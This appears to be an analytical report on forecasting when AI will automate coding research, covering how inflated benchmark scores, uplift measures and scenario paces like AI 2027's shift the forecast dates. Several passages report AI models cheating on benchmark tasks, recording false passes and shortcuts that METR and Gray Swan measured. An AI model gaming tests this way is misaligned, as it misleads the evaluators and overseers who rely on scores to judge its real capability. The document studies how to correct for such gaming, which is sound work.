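Here C is compute and L is the number of human researchers. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. In the second equation, α and ζ are the returns to extra labor and extra compute, and β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as the easy gains run out.

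People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f, the share of tasks AI can do, reaches one half, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. Better software raises f, and a higher f speeds up software research. The model makes some cautious assumptions, including that AI never does quite all of the work and that capability can't grow superexponentially unless the inputs do.

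Kwa drew most parameters at random from ranges based on other timeline models and on asking around. He assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x, and that raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. That date is most sensitive to β, which sets how steeply research returns diminish, and v, which sets how fast automation rises with effective compute. It falls after 2036 only when slow automation is combined with steeply diminishing returns.

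Even without time horizons, the forecast depends on benchmarks, because the fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency comes from the estimates discussed above. In a simplified version with constant growth rates and the middle value of each range, f rises from 37.5% to 99% in about 5.7 years. If a quarter of the software growth is inflation, it takes 6.7 years.

That extra year disappears if the forecaster estimates v from how fast automation has risen. Suppose AI could do 20% of research tasks in January 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The log-odds of f then rise by about 0.88 a year, and at that pace f reaches 99% just under six years after the second measurement, whatever the growth in effective compute. An inflated growth rate makes progress look faster and the distance to 99% look longer by the same factor, so the two errors cancel. METR lists repeated uplift studies as one way to estimate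 v, but the published range is a guess, so for now the discount applies.

Newer evidence on uplift comes from measures of merged code rather than benchmarks, but it can also be inflated. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. That is above the range the eight-parameter model assumed for January, though the two measures of uplift are not identical. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If agents write longer code for the same job, lines of code overstate output just as a leaked test overstates ability. Code length has less effect on a count of unusually demanding contributions. Epoch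 AI found that the share of working days on which collaborators on OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

The main objection to the eight-parameter model is that it is too confident. One of the AI Futures Model's developers called its near-certainty of 99% automation before 2040 implausible and doubted that measurements of uplift would give much narrower forecasts than time horizons do. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. The forecast is narrow partly because the input ranges have hard limits and the draws are independent, so unfavorable values seldom coincide. Software growth in early 2026, the input most exposed to benchmark inflation, is fixed at 5x. Replacing that value with Ho's interval of 2x to 50x in the simplified version gives dates from the start of 2029 to late 2034.

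## Checking scenario forecasts against later measurements

Most timeline models give one date, years away, that nobody can check until it arrives. A dated scenario is easier to test because it also contains figures for the months in between. The AI 2027 forecasters have used theirs to estimate that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's in February 2026, and 70 to 90% as fast in August. Benchmark results are only part of that estimate, and discounting them delays the implied date for the Automated Coder (AC) by four or five months. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google, which are much further from the predictions. That gap probably reflects the difficulty of real work more than inflated scores.

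### From a pace to a date

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave each figure in the scenario a pace. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, the scenario has a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two or three months after its April start. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. Lifland later put this pace at 0.44 in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

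To get a date, the forecaster divides the scenario's time by the pace:

real months = scenario months / pace

AI 2027 places full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months into the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 28, which gives August 2027. At 60%, they become 35, which gives March 2028. These match the dates for AC that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, which were mid-2027 at 75% and early 2028 at 60%.

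The division assumes that progress will continue at the same pace. In February the forecasters doubted this because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. At a 65% pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes place during 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth moved it to mid-2028 through mid-2030. This delays the start by roughly half a year, about as much as cutting the pace from 75% to 60% would. In August Kokotajlo gave the method little weight, and it moved his median for AC only one month earlier.

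### What goes into the grade

The February grade covered 15 predictions, seven of them about compute. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%. To keep compute from making up nearly half of the grade, the forecasters averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%. They argued that most of the uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI, which can't be resolved from compute figures.

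| Category | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
| Time horizons | METR's 80% horizon follows a path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead of the path | 1.04 |
| Uplift | AI speeds up software research 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Well behind | 0.17 |
| Revenue and valuation | $18 billion in annualized revenue; $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | About $20 billion; October 2025 | 0.80 |
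| Compute | Growth in capacity and in the largest training run | Mostly on pace | about 0.9 |

The paces for benchmark scores and compute are rough reconstructions. The benchmark pace is the best model's 2.5-point gain divided by the predicted 13-point gain, and the compute pace is a guess at what "mostly on pace" means as a number. The five paces average 0.62, which is inside the published range.

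AI 2027's clearest miss was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier review, reports more favorable scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But Epoch AI reported a best score of 80.9% at the end of the year, so the review's figures probably come from a more generous way of running the test, such as giving the model several tries. The median forecast for the same date in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was 88%, so other forecasters also expected too much.

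SWE-bench's solutions are public, and any contamination should have raised the models' scores toward the prediction. Discounting the scores could therefore widen the shortfall. If one in ten of the newer model's passes were false and none of the older model's were, the true score would have fallen from 72% to 67%, and the pace of progress would be negative.

The measured pace of progress in time horizons depends on the curve used for comparison. It was 1.04 relative to a typical simulated path that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 relative to the originally published graph, which contained an error. METR's November measurements suggest that progress has since fallen behind the typical path, which has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and if its 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth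 of that, it is four to eight hours. That corresponds to a pace of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on a curve that climbs from 15 minutes to 120 hours in 21 months, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

Uplift has the lowest pace in the table, at 0.17, and the forecasters think the grade is somewhat unfair. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that they had since lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift, and that uplift had risen about as fast as they expected but from a lower level. Lifland, replying to the same post, said progress had been 17% slower than predicted, which would make the pace 0.83. That is hard to reconcile with the August statement that uplift runs much slower than the other items. It would also raise the table's average to 0.75, outside the published range, so 0.17 is probably correct.

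### The pace without benchmark scores

The next table recalculates the average pace, and the AC date it implies, with some of the items discounted or left out.

| Items counted | Average pace | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.62 | January 2028 |
| All five, with horizons discounted | 0.55 | June 2028 |
| SWE-bench left out | 0.73 | August 2027 |
| SWE-bench left out, horizons discounted | 0.64 | December 2027 |
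| SWE-bench and horizons left out | 0.62 | January 2028 |
| Uplift left out | 0.73 | August 2027 |

If one in ten of the newest models' passes is false, as the discount assumes, an 80% horizon is too long by a factor of at least 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The typical path doubles about every three months at this stage, so the corrected horizon would match a point three or four months earlier on that path, and the pace would drop from 1.04 to roughly 0.7. The pace drops this much only if the inflation appeared after April 2025. It hardly changes if the starting horizon of 15 minutes was inflated to the same degree.

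Leaving out the SWE-bench item makes the forecast earlier because that item was so far behind. Leaving out horizons as well returns the pace to its original value. A forecaster who distrusts benchmarks therefore can't assume that ignoring them will give a later date.

The August grade already leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, which the forecasters considered old. Leaving out the benchmark predictions probably accounts for some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90%. Revenue had also grown faster than predicted. The biggest miss in August was public salience, which did not increase in the survey the forecasters used to track it. Public salience is a fair test of the scenario, but it has little direct effect on when AI can automate coding, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of the AC date.

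Uplift then went from far behind schedule to ahead of it. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of AI 2027. November 2026 is 19 months into the scenario, so the pace for uplift would be 24/19, or 1.26. Using that instead of 0.17 raises the average of the five to 0.84 and moves AC to about May 2027. Benchmark inflation could affect this uplift grade more than the old one, because METR measured Anthropic's progress with an index of benchmark scores.

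AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, but few other forecasts from early 2025 did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, the general public and most AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Progress was therefore between a third of the pace they predicted and the full pace, a range that includes every average in the table.

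A scenario's accuracy so far doesn't establish that its later predictions will come true. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, a fairly ordinary one up to early 2027 and then a sudden leap from strong benchmark results to AI doing most white-collar work. The blog's writer had argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who don't would make much the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, expecting useful evidence earlier, though it would need careful interpretation. On the reader's view, even a pace of 1 on the 2025 and 2026 items would be weak evidence about whether the leap will happen. Measurements of AI doing real research work are more direct evidence.

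### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

For his comparison, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. OpenAI's data come from a report on research acceleration, and Google's from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam converted from the same models' Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal horizons, and the horizons in AI 2027 were 111 and 114 times as long.

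The ratios are even larger if the comparison is with the best model available instead of the same model. Naam put the leading 80% horizon on September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those internal estimates are therefore only about 12 and 9 minutes. If the same-model ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal estimates, the matched models have horizons of six to seven hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra suggests an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, so 26.7 hours looks too high and the same-model ratios are the better guide. The ratios for AI 2027 may also be too large, if Naam took its horizons from the graph with the error.

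Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an OpenAI analysis that sorted the work of its researchers' coding agents into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Between January and August 2026, researchers gave the agents longer and more complex tasks, and success rates generally rose, though the agents seldom did high-level planning.

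Internal horizons and METR horizons are in the same unit but measure different things. Unlike METR's tasks, a researcher's request may be vague, depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, or have no obvious test of success. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own experts take, while METR uses newcomers' times, that alone would account for perhaps a fivefold difference between the two horizons.

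Naam also discusses the objection that some internal requests may be impossible as stated. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to this. Suppose that nobody could do 15% of the requests. The model would then have to succeed on about 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With success curves like those METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, that makes the horizon five to ten times shorter. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Impossible requests and a fivefold difference in timing could together produce a ratio of 25 to 50, even if the benchmark scores were not inflated.

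### Inflated scores or messy work

Inflated scores could produce the same ratio. On the curve for Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon is 33 times too long if about 17% of recorded passes are false. That share is close to the high discount, which is more plausible for Naam's horizons than for METR's own runs because Naam's come from ECI, not from runs that METR has reviewed.

A comparison at 50% success would help separate the two explanations. False passes on that scale would only about double a 50% horizon, so a much larger gap at 50% would have to come mainly from the tasks. Differences in timing would shorten the horizon by the same factor at both success rates. Impossible requests affect the calculation in the same way as false passes, so a forecaster can tell the two apart only by looking at the failed requests.

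In Hong's November 2026 trial, all six models fell short on the everyday tasks of Epoch AI's staff, which suggests that messy work is the cause. The two strongest on benchmarks, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had some of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, so it is harder to attribute their shortfall to shortcuts. The patches that project maintainers rejected in METR's study had also passed their tests without cheating.

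This evidence therefore mostly shows a gap between tidy tests and messy work, and only weakly suggests inflated scores. A correction for the gap belongs in the threshold. Lifland's twentyfold allowance there is only slightly too small if the ratios of 33 and 41 are right. If the ratios of 133 and 177 were right, correcting the allowance would add about three doublings, or 12 to 14 months at the 4.5-month doubling time in AI 2027.

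A widening gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would cause a larger delay than a constant one. A fixed allowance works only if real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, and Naam's figures for June to October suggest that OpenAI's did not. Four months of data from one company is little to extrapolate from, and OpenAI's staff may have made harder requests as the models improved, which would hold down the measured success rate. If the difference in growth persists, though, a forecaster should use the doubling time of the internal horizon instead of METR's.

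## Which inputs a discount moves most, and common errors in applying one

Discounting inflated scores moves the forecast date most when it changes the doubling time of the time horizon or the assumption of superexponential growth, because the date depends heavily on both. People most often want to discount the latest horizon, but changing it moves the date by only a few months. Inflated scores hardly affect thresholds, compute and revenue, which can move the date by a year or more.

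### The inputs in order

The table ranks ten inputs by how much a plausible discount delays the forecast date. The low, middle and high discounts are those for METR's horizons, with k at 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4. For comparison, the last column shows how far the date moves when forecasters disagree about the same input for other reasons.

| | Input | Can inflated scores distort it? | Delay from a discount | Shift from other disagreements |
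|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superexponential assumption | Partly, since METR's recent data support it but so do conceptual arguments | 6 to 7 months (middle) | Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to about 2050 |
| 2 | Doubling time | Yes, if inflation has been growing | Up to 6 months (middle) or 14 (high), including the effect on the starting horizon | 23 months, if growth slows to seven months per doubling after a year |
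| 3 | Algorithmic progress | Yes, since researchers measure it by matching benchmark scores | 5 to 8 months, if 18 to 25% of it is inflation | 20 months, between 3x and 10x a year |
| 4 | RE-Bench saturation date | Yes, more than any other input | 4 to 12 months (scores 20% too high) | 6 months, for a change of 0.25 in the ceiling |
| 5 | Starting horizon | Yes | 2 months (middle), or 6 for an 80% horizon | 13 months, across the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 |
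| 6 | Present uplift | Hardly, but staff may exaggerate it | 8 months, if 4x is really 2x | 31 months, between 4x and 1.04x |
| 7 | Uplift doubling time | Slightly, through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Small | 6 months, between 3.6 and 5 months |
| 8 | Revenue | Slightly, through ECI | Close to none | 14 to 17 months, for a tenfold change in the requirement |
| 9 | Milestone threshold | Only if the forecaster set it in inflated units | None | 19 months, between 3 and 125 years |
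| 10 | Compute growth | No | None | 10 months, if growth halves |

The delays come from different models, whose undiscounted waits range from roughly 20 to 43 months, so a difference of a month or two between rows means little. The delays also can't be added together, because that would count some corrections twice. The first two rows, for instance, are two ways of correcting for the same inflation in recent horizons.

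The RE-Bench saturation date would come first if inputs were ranked only by how many months a discount moves the forecast. It ranks fourth because the AI Futures Project dropped RE-Bench from its later model, and the leading models of late 2026 have probably reached the required score anyway. The starting horizon is also easy to inflate, but it is fairly unimportant. If growth is superexponential, the middle discount on it adds only about three weeks to the forecast.

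How much a discount moves the superexponential assumption, relative to other inputs, depends on why a forecaster holds it. A discount doesn't affect the conceptual arguments for it, and METR's data supported it only weakly even before a discount. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's version 1.1 results. The curves fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

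Uplift has a large effect on the forecast date, but the doubts about it concern surveys and trials more than benchmarks. A new kind of trial may help address them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

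Everyone in the trial has an AI model, so nobody has to agree to work without one, a requirement that had discouraged developers from joining METR's earlier trials. But the result only compares two models, so it doesn't measure uplift over working unaided. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.1 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them about twice as fast, which matches Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift. However, this was a pilot on one task, and a script's running time is the kind of clear target AI does best on.

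### Removing the same cheating twice

METR's published horizons already count detected cheating as failure, so a forecaster who discounts them by METR's own cheating figures discounts for the same cheating twice. A discount based on the difference between METR's published horizon and the one that counts cheating as success is a sign of this error.

Dividing GPT-5.4's published horizon of 5.7 hours by 2.3, the ratio between the two horizons that Smith reported, gives about 2.5 hours and delays the forecast date by more than four months for no good reason. A forecaster can correct this error by finding out how the publisher scored the runs and discounting only for the cheating that the scoring missed.

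### Discounting the horizon but not the threshold

Suppose a forecaster argues that today's best models have a horizon of 12 hours, still can't run a project, and will need a horizon 1,000 times as long to do so. The forecaster then decides that the 12 hours are inflated and cuts them to eight, but keeps the threshold at 12,000 hours. This adds about two months to the forecast with the middle discount and 4.5 months with the high one. The whole delay is spurious, because the forecaster calculated the threshold from the inflated figure.

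Dividing both numbers by k, or leaving both unchanged, corrects this. The full discount on the horizon is appropriate only when the threshold is derived from human work, such as a project that takes a person a month.

### Changing only one of two linked inputs

This error is easiest to see with uplift. Surveys of Anthropic staff gave 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. At that rate, uplift would reach the 20x that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder about five months after the second survey. If a skeptic cuts the 4x to 2x but keeps the two-month doubling time, the wait becomes about eight months. But if uplift rose from 1.25x to only 2x, the gain doubled about every 3.5 months, and the wait is about 15 months. Cutting only the April figure therefore adds about three months, less than a third of the full delay.

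Other inputs are linked in the same way. A longer doubling time goes with a shorter starting horizon, and slower algorithmic progress goes with a higher compute requirement if both estimates came from the same scores. By contrast, correcting an inflated RE-Bench score should change either the saturation date or the first gap after it, but not both.

### Applying one model's discount to the whole trend

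GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was at least 24 times as long when METR counted its cheating as success. That ratio is a poor guide to other models, because Gray Swan's cheating rates for the models of late 2026 ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. A forecaster who divides every horizon by one model's ratio leaves the doubling time unchanged and shortens the older horizons too much if those models rarely cheated. Dividing only the newest horizon makes the whole trend depend too much on one model.

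A forecaster can check how much one suspect model matters by refitting the trend without it. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) dropped each model in turn from its own time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. The doubling time was 4.7 months with every model included and stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was dropped. Over ten doublings, that moves the forecast date at most three months later or six months earlier. A forecaster who adds a year because one model cheated has probably also discounted models with no evidence of cheating.

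The better correction is to estimate the valid share, q, separately for each model, or at least for each developer and generation, and then refit the trend. Even a single source of error often affects some parts of the trend more than others. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one fix to the statistical model shortened recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. A 20% cut at the end of a two-year trend lengthens a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 3.8.

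### Treating messy work as contamination

Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and Naam found benchmark horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. Both figures are easy to misuse as discounts on scores, but they are far too large for that. Setting q to 0.5 to match the maintainers' rejection rate leaves every model without a 50% horizon. Dividing a horizon by 33 adds five doublings to the forecast, or 18 months at the current rate. If the threshold already includes Lifland's twentyfold allowance, about 16 of those months are counted twice.

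Testing a model on new, private tasks that are as clearly specified as the old ones would separate contamination from the gap between benchmarks and real work. If its score falls, the old score was contaminated. If it passes the new tasks but fails at a vague request from a colleague, the benchmark was sound and the job is harder than the benchmark. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work and reports that AI agents did worse on messier ones. A forecast should account for this gap once, in the threshold a model must reach, and not again by discounting its score.

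### Counting only the errors that lengthen timelines

A forecast that corrects for contamination, shortcuts and the messiness of real work, but not for factors that would move the date earlier, will probably give too late a date. For example, test scores can be too low because of weak elicitation, where the test setup fails to draw out what a model can do, often because it allows too few tokens.

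AISI limits its cybersecurity tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates what the best models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Success rates without the limit are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Another cybersecurity study suggests how much a larger token budget can lengthen a horizon. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts and a budget of two million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the best models' horizon at roughly three hours. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million tokens raised its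 horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This 3.4-fold increase is larger than the high discount, but some of it is luck, because retrying only the failed tasks would raise the score even with the same budget.

Tight token limits may also understate newer models more than older ones, which would make measured growth too slow as well as the measured level too low. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that models from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and in AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to software, mathematics and medicine.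 Larger budgets helped substantially on several of its seven benchmarks, and newer models usually did better at high budgets.

Some of these gains would not carry over to real work. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in one of two conditions they told it whether each answer was correct. A researcher with an open problem doesn't get that feedback. Keeping the first correct answer out of many is close to the best-of-K scoring that helped models on RE-Bench. The results from the condition without feedback are safer to use in a forecast.

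The software around a model also affects its score. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that, at Terminal-Bench's normal time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in OpenAI's own Codex software than in another agent program, Terminus-2. Most of the difference disappeared in tests with longer limits, up to 32 times the normal one, so the lower scores mainly reflected Terminus-2 being slower.

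This doesn't justify multiplying METR's horizons by 3.4. METR tries different agent programs on a small set of practice tasks before testing a model, and it checks afterward whether the model had enough tokens. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not hold for all software tasks. As with cheating, a correction should cover only what METR's checks missed, and nobody has measured how much that is.

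ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%, which nearly cancels the middle discount of 1.5. But one of the METR study's main authors had explained that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so counting every failure as evidence of a longer task overcorrects. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and correcting for that would lower the horizons.

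Shortcuts can even make a horizon too short. METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each model's results, so extra passes on the hardest tasks flatten the curve and can lower the 80% horizon. If a model's false passes are all on very long tasks, removing them could raise its 80% horizon, in which case dividing it by 3.2 would move it the wrong way. Rescoring the suspect runs and refitting the curve is then safer than using the formula.

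An error whose direction is unknown should widen the range of forecast dates without moving its center. For example, most of METR's long tasks have estimated rather than measured completion times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

### A procedure for a discounted forecast

1. List the inputs, the source of each value and the corrections that the source has already made.
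2. Choose low, middle and high values of q for the benchmark concerned, and convert each to a k with the tested model's own success curve. Add at least one case in which the scores are too low.
3. Change one input at a time and record how many months the date moves. An input that moves it by less than a month needs no further work.
4. Change the linked inputs together and recalculate. Adding up the separate delays gives the wrong total.
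5. Report the date for every case beside the undiscounted one.

The 36-month example starts from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and needs ten doublings of 3.6 months each, so the undiscounted date is February 2029. The table assumes that half of the inflation, on a logarithmic scale, was present all along and that the rest built up over the two years used to fit the trend. In the last row, the true horizon is 1.4 times the measured one, as it might be if METR's task lengths are too short.

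| Case | Change to the starting horizon only | Change to the doubling time only | Both | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (k = 1.1) | +0.5 months | +0.4 months | +0.9 months | March 2029 |
| Middle (k = 1.5) | +2.1 months | +1.7 months | +3.9 months | June 2029 |
| High (k = 2.4) | +4.5 months | +3.8 months | +8.8 months | November 2029 |
| Scores too low | −1.7 months | none | −1.7 months | December 2028 |

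The joint delay is a little longer than the sum of the separate delays because the extra doublings also happen at the slower rate. The four cases span 11 months. Across METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, the time needed for the same ten doublings varies by 18 months, so a forecaster should give that range as well and say which part of the spread comes from the discount.
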